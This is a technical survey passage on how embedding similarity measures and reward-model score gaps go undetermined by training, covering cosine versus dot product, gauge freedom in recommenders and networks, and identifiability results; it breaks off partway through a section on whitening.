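# Implicit metrics in learned embeddings and reward models

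## Embeddings, distances and reward models

An embedding is the vector of numbers that a trained model assigns to an input, such as a sentence or an image. A search system can store one embedding per document, compute another for the query, and rank the documents by their cosine similarity to the query, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Around 2019 many people built such systems on BERT, a language model trained mainly to fill in words hidden from a text. That training does not depend on the angle between the vectors of two sentences. BERT also does not produce a single vector for a sentence, so users averaged its outputs for the individual words. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) points out that this averaging departs from BERT's pretraining.

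Stored vectors were appealing because comparing them is fast. BERT can also judge two sentences by reading them together, but finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs of the network, or some 65 hours on one graphics processor of the time. With stored vectors it takes about five seconds. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which reports these figures, also tests whether the cosines of averaged BERT vectors agree with people's ratings of how alike two sentences are. The rank correlation averaged 54.81 over seven datasets, where 100 would mean the same ordering as the human one. Averages of GloVe vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context, reached 61.32. Two other common distances gave roughly the same results as cosine. The test used pairs of sentences rather than searches, but search by meaning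 also depends on ordering sentences correctly by similarity.

People probably expected cosines to work for learned embeddings because they had worked for earlier document vectors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the practice to a scheme that Salton and colleagues published in 1975, in which each coordinate of a document's vector is the weight of one word. A high cosine between two of these vectors means that the texts use the same words in similar proportions. The same formula is used for learned embeddings, but a high cosine no longer has such a simple interpretation because nobody assigns a meaning to each output of a neural network.

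### Four ways to compare two vectors

For vectors $x$ and $y$, the inner product (or dot product) and the Euclidean distance are

$$x\cdot y=\sum_i x_i y_i, \qquad d_E(x,y)=\lVert x-y\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert=\sqrt{x\cdot x}$ is the length of $x$. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out of the inner product, and Mahalanobis distance puts a matrix $M$ inside the Euclidean formula:

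$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}, \qquad d_M(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}M\,(x-y)}.$$

$M$ is usually the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. Mahalanobis distance then measures a difference relative to the data's spread in that direction, so a gap of 3 along a direction where the data vary widely matters less than a gap of 2 along a direction where they hardly vary. If $M$ is the identity matrix, Mahalanobis distance equals Euclidean distance.

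Suppose a query is at $(4,0)$ and two documents, A and B, are at $(4,2)$ and $(1,0)$. The data have a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two axes are uncorrelated.

| Measure | Query and A | Query and B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product (higher is closer) | 16 | 4 | A |
| Euclidean distance (lower is closer) | 2 | 3 | A |
| Cosine similarity (higher is closer) | 0.89 | 1 | B |
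| Mahalanobis distance (lower is closer) | 2 | 1 | B |

The three vectors alone don't determine which ranking is right. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) aptly calls every metric a geometric hypothesis. Using Euclidean distance means assuming that all axes matter equally and that vector length is meaningful. Using cosine means assuming that only direction is meaningful, and using Mahalanobis distance means assuming a particular correlation structure.

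Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a function $d$ that meets three conditions for all points $x$, $y$ and $z$:

- $d(x,y)\ge 0$, and $d(x,y)=0$ exactly when $x=y$;
- $d(x,y)=d(y,x)$;
- $d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z)$, the triangle inequality.

The triangle inequality implies that two points both close to a third cannot be far from each other. A pseudometric satisfies all the requirements of a metric, except that distinct points can have distance zero.

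Euclidean distance is a metric, and so is Mahalanobis distance as long as $M$ gives some weight to every direction. If $M$ gives a direction no weight, points that differ only in that direction are at distance zero from each other, and the result is a pseudometric. The inner product is not a distance. In the example, the query's inner product with itself is 16 and its inner product with $(8,0)$ is 32, so by that measure the query is more similar to $(8,0)$ than to itself.

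People often convert cosine similarity into "cosine distance", $1-\cos(x,y)$, which is not a metric. It is zero between the query and document B, although they are different points. It also violates the triangle inequality. For directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance is 0.29 for each 45-degree step but 1 between 0 and 90 degrees. This does little harm to ranking when all vectors have length 1, because cosine distance then equals half the squared Euclidean distance, as Bouhsine shows, so both put neighbours in the same order. The angle itself does obey the triangle inequality.

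A metric on vectors is in general only a pseudometric on the inputs, because a model can assign the same vector to different texts. For example, averaging GloVe word vectors gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same vector, because the average ignores word order. No distance computed from these vectors can distinguish the two sentences.

### How a reward model scores a response

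Reward models bring this geometry into the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train a second language model, the policy, to write responses that score well. To build the reward model they usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach a linear layer with a single output, the design that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as typical. Write $h(x,y)$ for the vector that the network's final layer produces for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The score is

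$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)+b,$$

with a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, which together make up the reward head.

Training needs a link between scores and choices. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one by assuming that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards. If $y_w$ is the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one that lost, then

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

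and the loss is the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the dataset. A reward model that puts the chosen response 2 points ahead predicts the choice with probability 0.88 and incurs a loss of 0.13. With equal scores the loss is 0.69, and with the chosen response 2 points behind it is 2.13. The constant $b$ cancels in the subtraction, and according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) even unlimited comparisons recover the rewards only up to an additive constant.

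The reward model defines a distance between responses, even though none appears in this loss. If two responses have representations $h$ and $h'$, the gap between their scores is $|w\cdot(h-h')|$, which depends only on how far apart the representations are along the direction $w$. This gap is a pseudometric rather than a metric, because two different responses with equal scores are at distance zero, however little they have in common.

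### Three ways in which a metric is implicit

A distance or similarity is implicit when a model, its training or its users rely on it although nobody specified or tested it. "Metric" is a loose term here that includes inner products and cosines. The reliance can begin after training, when a user picks a formula, or it can be part of the training procedure. An optimiser can also maximise the similarity.

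Recommender systems provide an example of people applying a metric to embeddings after training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study models that predict what a user will consume from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Practitioners commonly compare two items by the cosine of their vectors. The training objective did not include this cosine, and for some of these models it can take arbitrary values.

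Scoring documents with a different function from the one a model was trained with can make its rankings much worse. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, trained a search model called Contriever so that the length of a document's vector could carry information. The model scored 33.4 on a standard 100-point measure of ranking quality when it used dot product, which takes that length into account, but 27.3 when it used cosine, which discards it. Dot product is not always better, however. Another of their models, built on the language model Qwen, had not learned to encode useful information in vector length, and using the length made its rankings worse. *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (2023) advises against swapping one scoring function for another in a trained retriever.

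Software makes the choice of similarity measure easy to overlook. Sentence Transformers, a popular embedding library, uses cosine by default, and a user can change this with one argument, according to its documentation page *Semantic Textual Similarity*. The library's catalogue, *Pretrained Models*, lists some search models as tuned for the dot product and others as producing vectors of length 1, for which cosine, dot product and Euclidean distance all give the same ranking. A user who accepts the default for a model from elsewhere may not have this information.

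Reward model training relies on a metric without any user's involvement. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, work out the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, which sets the size and direction of each training update. For the weight vector $w$ and a single pair of responses, its length is

$$\big(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big)\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert,$$

where $r_w,h_w$ and $r_l,h_l$ are the scores and representations of the chosen and the rejected response. The left factor measures how wrong the prediction was. The right factor is the Euclidean distance between the two representations, and nobody put it there on purpose. If the model misranks two pairs by the same margin, and the responses in one pair lie ten times as far apart as those in the other, the gradient on $w$ from that pair is ten times as long.

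Developers then train the policy against the finished reward model. With $w$ and $b$ fixed, the score depends only on the inner product of the response's representation $h$ with $w$, so the policy learns to write responses that move $h$ along $w$. Errors in this similarity can do more harm than they do in search, where a misleading cosine puts a poor document on a list and the reader skips it. A policy in training produces many responses, and the updates favour those with the highest scores, including any scored too high by mistake. Errors that would be rare among ordinary responses can therefore become common.

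### Similarity as a training target

In explicit metric learning the similarity is itself what training adjusts. The data say which inputs belong together, and the loss penalises vectors that disagree. The simplest version uses graded pairs: Reimers and Gurevych computed the cosine between two sentence vectors and trained the network to bring it close to a human rating. Another version uses triplets of an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ that should be near it and a negative $n$ that should be farther away. With $s_a$, $s_p$ and $s_n$ for their embeddings, the triplet loss is

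$$\max\big(\lVert s_a-s_p\rVert-\lVert s_a-s_n\rVert+\epsilon,\;0\big).$$

The margin $\epsilon$, set to 1 here, is how much closer to the anchor the positive must be than the negative. If the positive is at distance 1.2 and the negative at 1.5, the loss is 0.7 and training widens the gap between the two distances. If they are at 0.5 and 2.0, the loss is zero and the triplet has no effect on training.

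The triplets alone determine what "near" means. In one dataset, the positive was a sentence from the same section of a Wikipedia article as the anchor, and the negative came from a different section of that article. In one triplet, the anchor is about the broadcaster Alice Arnold joining a BBC drama company in 1988, the positive is about her gaining media attention in 2012, and the negative is about her playing golf. After training on about 1.8 million such triplets, the model placed the positive closer to the anchor than the negative in 80 per cent of new cases, compared with 74 per cent for an earlier system. It had learned to treat sentences from the same section as similar, which is reasonable but not what everyone means by the word.

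Contrastive losses set one positive against many negatives at once. The common form, InfoNCE, is, for a query $q$, a matching document $d^+$ and non-matching documents $d_1^-,\dots,d_k^-$,

$$-\log\frac{e^{\alpha s(q,d^+)}}{e^{\alpha s(q,d^+)}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{\alpha s(q,d_i^-)}},$$

where $s$ is the chosen similarity and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. With a single negative this reduces to $-\log\sigma\big(\alpha s(q,d^+)-\alpha s(q,d^-)\big)$, the Bradley-Terry loss with a scaled similarity in place of the reward. The developer still has to choose $s$, and Feng and Watanabe find that fields have inherited the choice "largely by convention". CLIP, a contrastive model that embeds images and captions in one space, scales every vector to length 1 before computing the loss, so there the cosine is at least the quantity that training shaped.

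The distinction between explicit and implicit metrics is less clear than these formulas suggest. The best-known result in *Sentence-BERT* is that fine-tuning raised the average correlation with human ratings from 54.81 to 74.89. In that experiment, the network learned to classify sentence pairs as entailing, contradicting or neutral from the two vectors and their coordinate-by-coordinate differences. The loss did not include cosine. Reimers and Gurevych applied it afterwards, as users of plain BERT had, and got far better results. An implicit metric can therefore be good, but they had to compare it with human ratings to find out.

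Such comparisons are still needed after explicit training, because the loss constrains the similarity only on the kinds of input in the training data. *Sentence-BERT* tested this with pairs of arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, using the cosine as the direct training target. The correlation with human ratings was 74.13 when training and test data covered all three topics, but 50.65 when the model was trained on two topics and tested on the third. Part of that drop occurs because a new topic is harder for any model, since BERT reading both arguments together also fell, from 74.84 to 57.23. The remaining gap of nearly 7 points between the two models on the unseen topic comes from the embedding approach, which has to place each argument correctly without access to the one it will be compared with.

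The obvious fix, adding the missing kind of input to the training data, can make a model worse at other tasks. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) studies sentences that differ by a swapped role or a shifted negation. A fixed cosine threshold cannot reliably tell these from paraphrases, at least under the paper's assumptions about how pooled embeddings combine words. Training a small retrieval model on such sentences lowered its average score on general search tasks from 0.439 to 0.401.

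## Why training can leave distances undetermined

In some of the recommender models that Steck and colleagues study, the cosine similarity between two items can change without changing any prediction. The argument for this is short and applies to many other models.

1. A model's predictions depend on a representation $h$ only through a product $Wh$, where $W$ holds the weights of the next layer.
2. For any invertible matrix $D$, replacing $h$ with $Dh$ and $W$ with $WD^{-1}$ keeps every prediction, because $WD^{-1}Dh=Wh$.
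3. Most of these replacements change the cosines between representations.
4. Therefore the predictions do not determine the cosines.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls the free choice of $D$ a gauge freedom, a term from physics for a change of description with no observable effect. The exceptions in step 3 are rotations and reflections, with or without uniform scaling, because these are the only choices of $D$ that preserve all angles.

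Suppose a recommender represents two items by the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and a user by $(1,2)$, and predicts the user's interest in each item by the dot product. The scores are 3 and $-1$, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of each item by 3 and divide the user's first coordinate by 3, the scores are still $1+2=3$ and $1-2=-1$, but the cosine between the items is now $(9-1)/10=0.8$. If we shrink the items' first coordinate instead, the cosine becomes negative.

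| Factor on the items' first coordinate | Items | User | Scores | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ | $(1,2)$ | 3 and $-1$ | 0 |
| 3 | $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ | $(\tfrac13,2)$ | 3 and $-1$ | 0.8 |
| $\tfrac13$ | $(\tfrac13,1)$ and $(\tfrac13,-1)$ | $(3,2)$ | 3 and $-1$ | $-0.8$ |

Multiplying the items' first coordinate by $s$ gives a cosine of $(s^2-1)/(s^2+1)$, which can take any value strictly between $-1$ and $1$ depending on $s$. All these models make the same recommendations, but someone reading the cosines would call the items unrelated in the first model, similar in the second and opposed in the third. Euclidean distance has the same problem. Tripling the items' second coordinate instead of the first increases the distance between them from 2 to 6.

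After a change of coordinates, parallel vectors stay parallel, and a vector halfway between two others stays halfway between them. A linear layer can compute from $Dh$ anything that another linear layer can compute from $h$. But if the item vectors are linearly independent, $D$ can make their cosines match those of any other linearly independent set of the same size.

The argument applies directly to a reward model, whose score is $w\cdot h+b$. Replacing $h$ with $Dh$ and $w$ with $(D^{-1})^{\top}w$ keeps every response's score the same but changes the distances between the responses' representations. The change in distances affects what the model learns from further training.

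### Two penalties in matrix factorisation

The argument covers only predictions, but a training objective usually also penalizes large weights, which can determine $D$. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties in a linear model where they can solve for the optimum exactly. Let $X$ be a table that records which of $p$ items each user has consumed, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates $X$ by $XAB^{\top}$, where $A$ and $B$ each have $p$ rows and $k$ columns. Row $i$ of $B$ is the embedding of item $i$. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of $A$ for the items the user has consumed, and the prediction is the dot product of the user and item embeddings.

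Writing $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ for the sum of a matrix's squared entries, the objective with a penalty on the product is

$$\min_{A,B}\;\lVert X-XAB^{\top}\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert AB^{\top}\rVert_F^2,$$

and the objective with separate penalties on the user and item embeddings is

$$\min_{A,B}\;\lVert X-XAB^{\top}\rVert_F^2+\lambda\left(\lVert XA\rVert_F^2+\lVert B\rVert_F^2\right).$$

For any diagonal matrix $D$, replacing $A$ with $AD$ and $B$ with $BD^{-1}$ rescales each latent dimension by inverse factors for users and items but leaves the product $AB^{\top}$ unchanged. Both terms of the product-penalty objective depend on $A$ and $B$ only through this product, so every such rescaling gives the same objective value.

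With separate penalties, rescaling a latent dimension still leaves the fit unchanged, but it changes the penalty. Suppose that in one dimension the column of user coordinates has length 4 and the column of item coordinates has length 1. That dimension contributes $16+1=17$ to the penalty. Halving the user coordinates and doubling the item coordinates makes both lengths 2 and lowers the contribution to $4+4=8$, the minimum under rescaling. The two columns therefore have equal lengths at the optimum. Only rotations remain free, and they do not change cosines.

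The product penalty gives its strangest result when $k=p$, so that the model has as many latent dimensions as items. Let $X=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ be the singular value decomposition of the data, with singular values $\sigma_i$. The optimal product is then

$$AB^{\top}=V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda/\sigma_i^2}\right)V^{\top}.$$

The objective has the same value however the diagonal matrix in the middle is divided between $A$ and $B$. If all of it goes into $A$, then $B=V$. The rows of $V$ are perpendicular to each other, so the cosine between any two different items is 0. Ranking items for a user by cosine still gives the same order as the dot product, because every item vector has length 1. If all of the diagonal matrix goes into $B$, the items generally have nonzero cosines with one another, while the cosines between users equal those between their raw rows in $X$.

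Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and fitted models with 50 latent dimensions. They plotted the item cosines for three rescalings of the product-penalty solution, none of them extreme, and the plots looked very different. The separate penalties gave yet another pattern. They compared the plots by eye and did not measure how well each set of cosines recovered the clusters, so the comparison shows that the choice of rescaling and penalty affects the cosines, but not which choice is best.

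Separate penalties give unique cosines, but the paper leaves open whether these are the best available. It also cites earlier work in which the product penalty predicted held-out data more accurately. A developer who selects the objective by accuracy may therefore get arbitrary cosines. Cosines between the rows of the prediction matrix $XAB^{\top}$ avoid this problem because they do not depend on $D$.

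Developers who intend to interpret the factors sometimes fix their scale deliberately. In Community Notes, users of the social network X write and rate notes on misleading posts. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) models these ratings partly by a product $\rho_i\beta_j$, in which $\rho_i$ belongs to the rater. Doubling every $\rho_i$ and halving every $\beta_j$ would leave the product unchanged, so the model adds one penalty that pulls $\rho_i$ towards 1 and another that keeps $\beta_j$ small. The paper acknowledges that these choices are conventions.

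### Changing the coordinates of a trained network

Cain measured how much cosines can change in small neural networks. He trained a two-layer network on Digits, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, then multiplied its hidden-layer representations by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the final classifier. All predictions stayed the same, and the network's raw outputs changed by at most about 0.000015, which is rounding error. But the cosine between two images' representations changed by 0.133 on average.

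He did the same with a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The average change in cosine was smaller, at 0.050. For each image he also compared the ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation, using the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in at least one. It averaged about 0.72 in both experiments. Two lists of ten that share $m$ members have an overlap of $m/(20-m)$, so 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours. About 16 per cent of the neighbours therefore changed, not roughly 28 per cent as Cain concludes.

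The size of the effect depends on how unevenly the matrix stretches the space. Its condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest, and equals 1 for a rotation, which does not change cosines. At a condition number of 20, the cosines in the CIFAR-10 network changed by 0.08 on average and the overlap fell to 0.63. About 37 per cent of images had a different nearest neighbour, because a small change in cosine can change which image is nearest when several are almost equally close.

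The predictions must stay the same by algebra, so the experiment shows only how much the neighbours change for the matrices Cain chose. He inserted those matrices by hand at a single layer of small models, and the CIFAR-10 network was only 68 per cent accurate after five passes through the data. The experiment gives no evidence that two ordinary training runs would differ by a matrix with a condition number of 20.

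A layer's structure can also limit how its representation can be changed. Many hidden layers end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying the output by a general matrix produces negative values, which the original layer could never output. The coordinates can still be reordered or rescaled by positive factors, but most other changes are impossible. This restriction doesn't apply when the representation comes directly from a linear layer or, as in a recommender, from a table of learned vectors.

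### Whether normalising during training removes the freedom

Bouhsine accepts the result about matrix factorisation but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. He argues that the problem comes from using cosine on vectors trained without it, and that constraining the vectors to length 1 during training removes the freedom. He concedes that normalising them after training does not help, because this does not change their cosines.

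Bouhsine states the claim about training precisely in his Proposition 8. Suppose a model's loss depends on its user and item vectors only through their dot products, and every item vector must have length 1. He claims that any positive diagonal rescaling other than the identity then changes the length of at least one item vector. His proof starts from the fact that if an item vector keeps length 1, the changes in its squared coordinates must add up to zero. He infers that the vector has a zero coordinate on every axis that the rescaling changes. That inference is wrong, because an increase on one axis can cancel a decrease on another.

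Neither paper contains the counterexample and repair that follow. The items $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ both have length 1, and their cosine is 0. Each has squared coordinates 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the first squared coordinate by 1.5 and the second by 0.5 gives 0.75 and 0.25. These still add up to 1, so both items stay on the unit circle, at about $(0.87,0.5)$ and $(0.87,-0.5)$, but their cosine is now $0.75-0.25=0.5$. Dividing the users' first coordinates by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and their second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ keeps every score the same, and the users' lengths are unconstrained. The constraint therefore still allows rescaling that changes cosines, so Proposition 8 is false as stated.

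A stronger condition on the items repairs it. Let $b_1,\dots,b_n$ be the unit item vectors in $k$ dimensions, and let $M$ be any invertible matrix, diagonal or not, for which every $Mb_j$ also has length 1. Then

$$b_j^{\top}(M^{\top}M-I)\,b_j=0\qquad\text{for every } j.$$

The matrix $S=M^{\top}M-I$ is symmetric, and $b_j^{\top}Sb_j$ is the sum of the entrywise products of $S$ and the outer product $b_jb_j^{\top}$. If the items' outer products span all symmetric $k\times k$ matrices, this sum is zero for every item only when $S=0$. Then $M^{\top}M=I$, so $M$ is a rotation or reflection and the cosines do not change.

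If the items span the space but their outer products do not span the symmetric matrices, then some nonzero symmetric $S$ satisfies $b_j^{\top}Sb_j=0$ for every item $b_j$. For a small $\varepsilon$, a matrix $M$ with $M^{\top}M=I+\varepsilon S$ keeps every item at length 1 but changes the cosine between at least two items.

A symmetric matrix in two dimensions has three free entries, but the counterexample has only two items. Adding $(1,0)$ as a third item rules out the rescaling, which would give that item a length of about 1.22. In $k$ dimensions, the condition requires at least $k(k+1)/2$ items. For 50 dimensions this is 1,275, more than the 1,000 items in the simulation by Steck and colleagues, so unit-length items alone would not have made the cosines unique there. An encoder that normalises its output for every possible input will usually meet the condition easily.

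Bouhsine's practical advice therefore holds up in most cases of interest, though for a different reason from the one he gives. The advice matters most for similarities that the loss does not contain. A model trained to match queries with documents by cosine predicts query-document cosines, but users may also compare documents with each other. The spanning condition ensures that the predictions also determine these document-document cosines uniquely. This is a weaker guarantee than Bouhsine's claim that the scores of such models reflect genuine semantic relationships.

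Figure 3 of the same paper contains a separate error. Bouhsine applies one rescaling to two items and states that their inner product is unchanged. For the items $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, doubling the first coordinate and halving the second changes their inner product from 0 to $4-0.25=3.75$. The inner product between an item and a user does stay the same, because the user receives the inverse rescaling. Bouhsine's proofs do not use the mistaken statement.

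### What ordinary training selects

A practitioner could object that nobody picks $D$ at random. The starting point and procedure of training may select sensible coordinates even when the predictions do not. The most obvious influence is weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Steck and colleagues compare it to their separate penalties, which do make the cosines unique.

Gradient descent can have a similar effect without any penalty. When a model predicts with a product $UV^{\top}$, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $U^{\top}U-V^{\top}V$ constant throughout training. Singh (2026) restates this known result in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. The diagonal of this matrix contains the differences in squared length between matching columns of $U$ and $V$. If both matrices start close to zero, matching columns end with almost equal lengths, as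 they would with separate penalties. If the matrices start out unbalanced, they stay unbalanced, and the final cosines depend on the starting point.

Even when the columns are balanced, the item cosines can depend on how the model is parameterised. A recommender can store the matrix $A$ and compute user vectors as $XA$, or store the user vectors directly. Gradient descent balances $B$ against $A$ in the first case and against the user vectors in the second. The two versions can make the same predictions with different item cosines. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that a claim about an optimiser's bias is incomplete without the parameterisation and the normalisation conventions.

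Most neural networks are trained with Adam or a variant of it rather than plain gradient descent. Adam adjusts each weight's step according to the size of that weight's past gradients, so its path depends on the choice of axes. Singh tested this with pairs of transformers that computed exactly the same function at the start of training. An attention head compares words through the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and rotating both matrices together leaves that product unchanged. Singh rotated them in one copy, then trained both copies on the same data in the same order. The task was addition modulo 47, and he removed the components that would have made the symmetry inexact.

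The two copies stayed together under plain gradient descent, apart from rounding error, but separated at the first step under Adam. After that step, their outputs differed ten thousand times more than those of two copies that began with a tiny random difference in their weights. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56 per cent relative to their size. A version of Adam with one shared step size for all weights kept the copies together, so Adam's separate step size for each weight caused the split.

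The optimiser's influence is also systematic. In another experiment, Singh used several optimisers to reconstruct a 40-by-40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. The true matrix had rank 3, so three directions accounted for all of it. Adam's relative error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at step sizes spanning two orders of magnitude, while the shared-step version reached 0.20. Adding weight decay would pull all the optimisers towards solutions of lower rank, but it would not make Adam insensitive to rotations, because rotation does not change the penalty.

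These experiments are relevant because the choice of coordinates had a large and repeatable effect on the result, even though it had no effect on the initial predictions. However, they do not measure similarities between embeddings, and the optimiser changes what the model learns as well as the coordinates used to represent it.

Normalisation layers do not always fix the distances between embeddings. Such a layer typically rescales a vector to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If the next layer is linear, doubling one gain and halving the matching weights in that layer changes those distances but no predictions. A reward model whose last layers have this form therefore has learned parameters that allow the same kind of rescaling as in the recommender example. Layer normalisation without gains, placed just before a cosine loss, would not allow this rescaling,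 because the loss would depend on the angles between the vectors.

The cosines of a trained model depend on the penalty, the starting point, the optimiser and how the program stores its parameters. They are not random, and the same training setup may produce similar cosines every time. They may also be useful, as they were for Reimers and Gurevych's sentence vectors, but a model's accurate predictions alone are not evidence that its cosines are useful.

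### Models with nearly the same predictions

Two separately trained models almost never agree exactly, so it is natural to ask what near agreement implies about their representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that assign label $y$ to input $x$ with probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}},$$

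where $f(x)$ is the embedding of the input and $g(y)$ is a vector for the label. Language models that predict the next token have this form at their last layer, with tokens as labels.

The paper takes from earlier work the theorem that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label, then $f(x)=Af'(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$. Their embeddings can therefore differ only by an invertible linear transformation. The theorem requires the embeddings and the differences between label vectors to each span the whole space, which is possible only if there are more labels than dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens as labels and at most a few thousand dimensions.

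Under this theorem, the linear structure of the embeddings is identifiable but their distances are not. The theorem therefore supports comparing embeddings with measures that ignore invertible linear maps, such as canonical correlation, which finds matching directions in two sets of vectors. The mean canonical correlation is 1 when each set is a linear transformation of the other, and near 0 when they have no linear relation.

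Near agreement between two models' predictions guarantees much less about their embeddings than exact agreement does. Ordinary classifier training reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of disagreement between probability distributions, which is zero when they are identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map relates their embeddings. In their construction, both models place nearly all probability on the same label for each input, but the clusters of inputs are in a different order in each model. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident, so the probabilities of all other labels shrink towards zero. Those small probabilities contain the information about which clusters are neighbours, and the KL divergence gives them almost no weight.

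In a numerical example, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the label vectors grew from length 3 to length 18, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

Real training runs can also rearrange clusters. The same researchers twice trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in the other. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55, so similar performance does not imply similar neighbours. The two models' distributions were not nearly equal, however, as the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so larger models may agree better than this pair did.

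A different measure of disagreement gives a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits, the scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before their conversion into probabilities, after centring them so that they sum to zero for each input. If the root mean squared difference between two models' logits is small enough, their embeddings must be close to linear transformations of each other. The KL divergence also bounds this difference when every label has probability at least $\tau$, but the bound is very loose:

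$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With $\tau=0.01$, the largest possible value for 100 classes, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 8,500. A KL divergence of 0.001 would still allow a squared logit difference of 8.5.

The difference matters in distillation, where developers train a student model to imitate a teacher. In one experiment, the teacher classified synthetic images of birds into 33 classes, and its embeddings also encoded an attribute such as crest colour. The researchers trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher and others to match its logits, then tested whether a linear classifier could recover the attribute from each student's embeddings.

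| Model | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy on attribute | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give an accuracy of about 0.03, so the student trained on KL divergence classified slightly better than its teacher but kept almost none of the linearly readable information about the attribute. Matching logits also has a drawback, because the student copies the teacher's scores for very unlikely labels, and those scores may be noise. The experiments did not include language models.

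Nielsen and colleagues note, however, that other researchers have found linearly similar representations after ordinary training, perhaps because of what happens early in training. They also cite a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues in which different models' representations were more alike in their nearest neighbours than by linear measures of similarity. If that finding is general, nearest neighbours may be more stable in practice than the theory alone suggests. But even the student with a canonical correlation of 0.99 may not have had the same cosines as its teacher, because canonical correlation ignores the linear changes that alter cosines.

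These guarantees require more labels than dimensions, so they do not cover reward models, whose reward head has a single output. Reward scores leave more undetermined than a choice of linear coordinates. If $w=(1,0)$, the score depends only on the first coordinate of the representation, and the second can be any function of the prompt and response. Two responses with equal scores could therefore be at distance 0 in one model and 1,000 in another. In practice, developers start from a pretrained language model, so the coordinates that the reward head ignores are not arbitrary and probably reflect pretraining and fine-tuning. However, the reward scores alone are not enough to confirm that the resulting distances are sensible.

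## Ways to choose a distance for a stated reason

A model's predictions do not determine its distances, so anyone who wants a meaningful distance has to add a requirement. Requiring the distance to stay the same under every linear change of coordinates leads to whitening. Requiring unrelated concepts to be perpendicular leads to the causal inner product, and requiring latent distances to match lengths measured in the data leads to the pullback metric. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly divides the claim that language models represent concepts as directions into a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

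### Whitening

Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $hh^{\top}$ over a dataset of representations $h$. Whitening multiplies every representation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. After whitening, the inner product of two representations $u$ and $v$ is $u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$, and the Euclidean distance between them is the Mahalanobis distance with $M=\Sigma^{-1}$.

This inner product survives any invertible linear change of coordinates. If every $h$ becomes $Ah$, then $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, and

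$$(Au)^{\top}(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}(Av)=u^{\top}A^{\top}(A^{\top})^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}Av=u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

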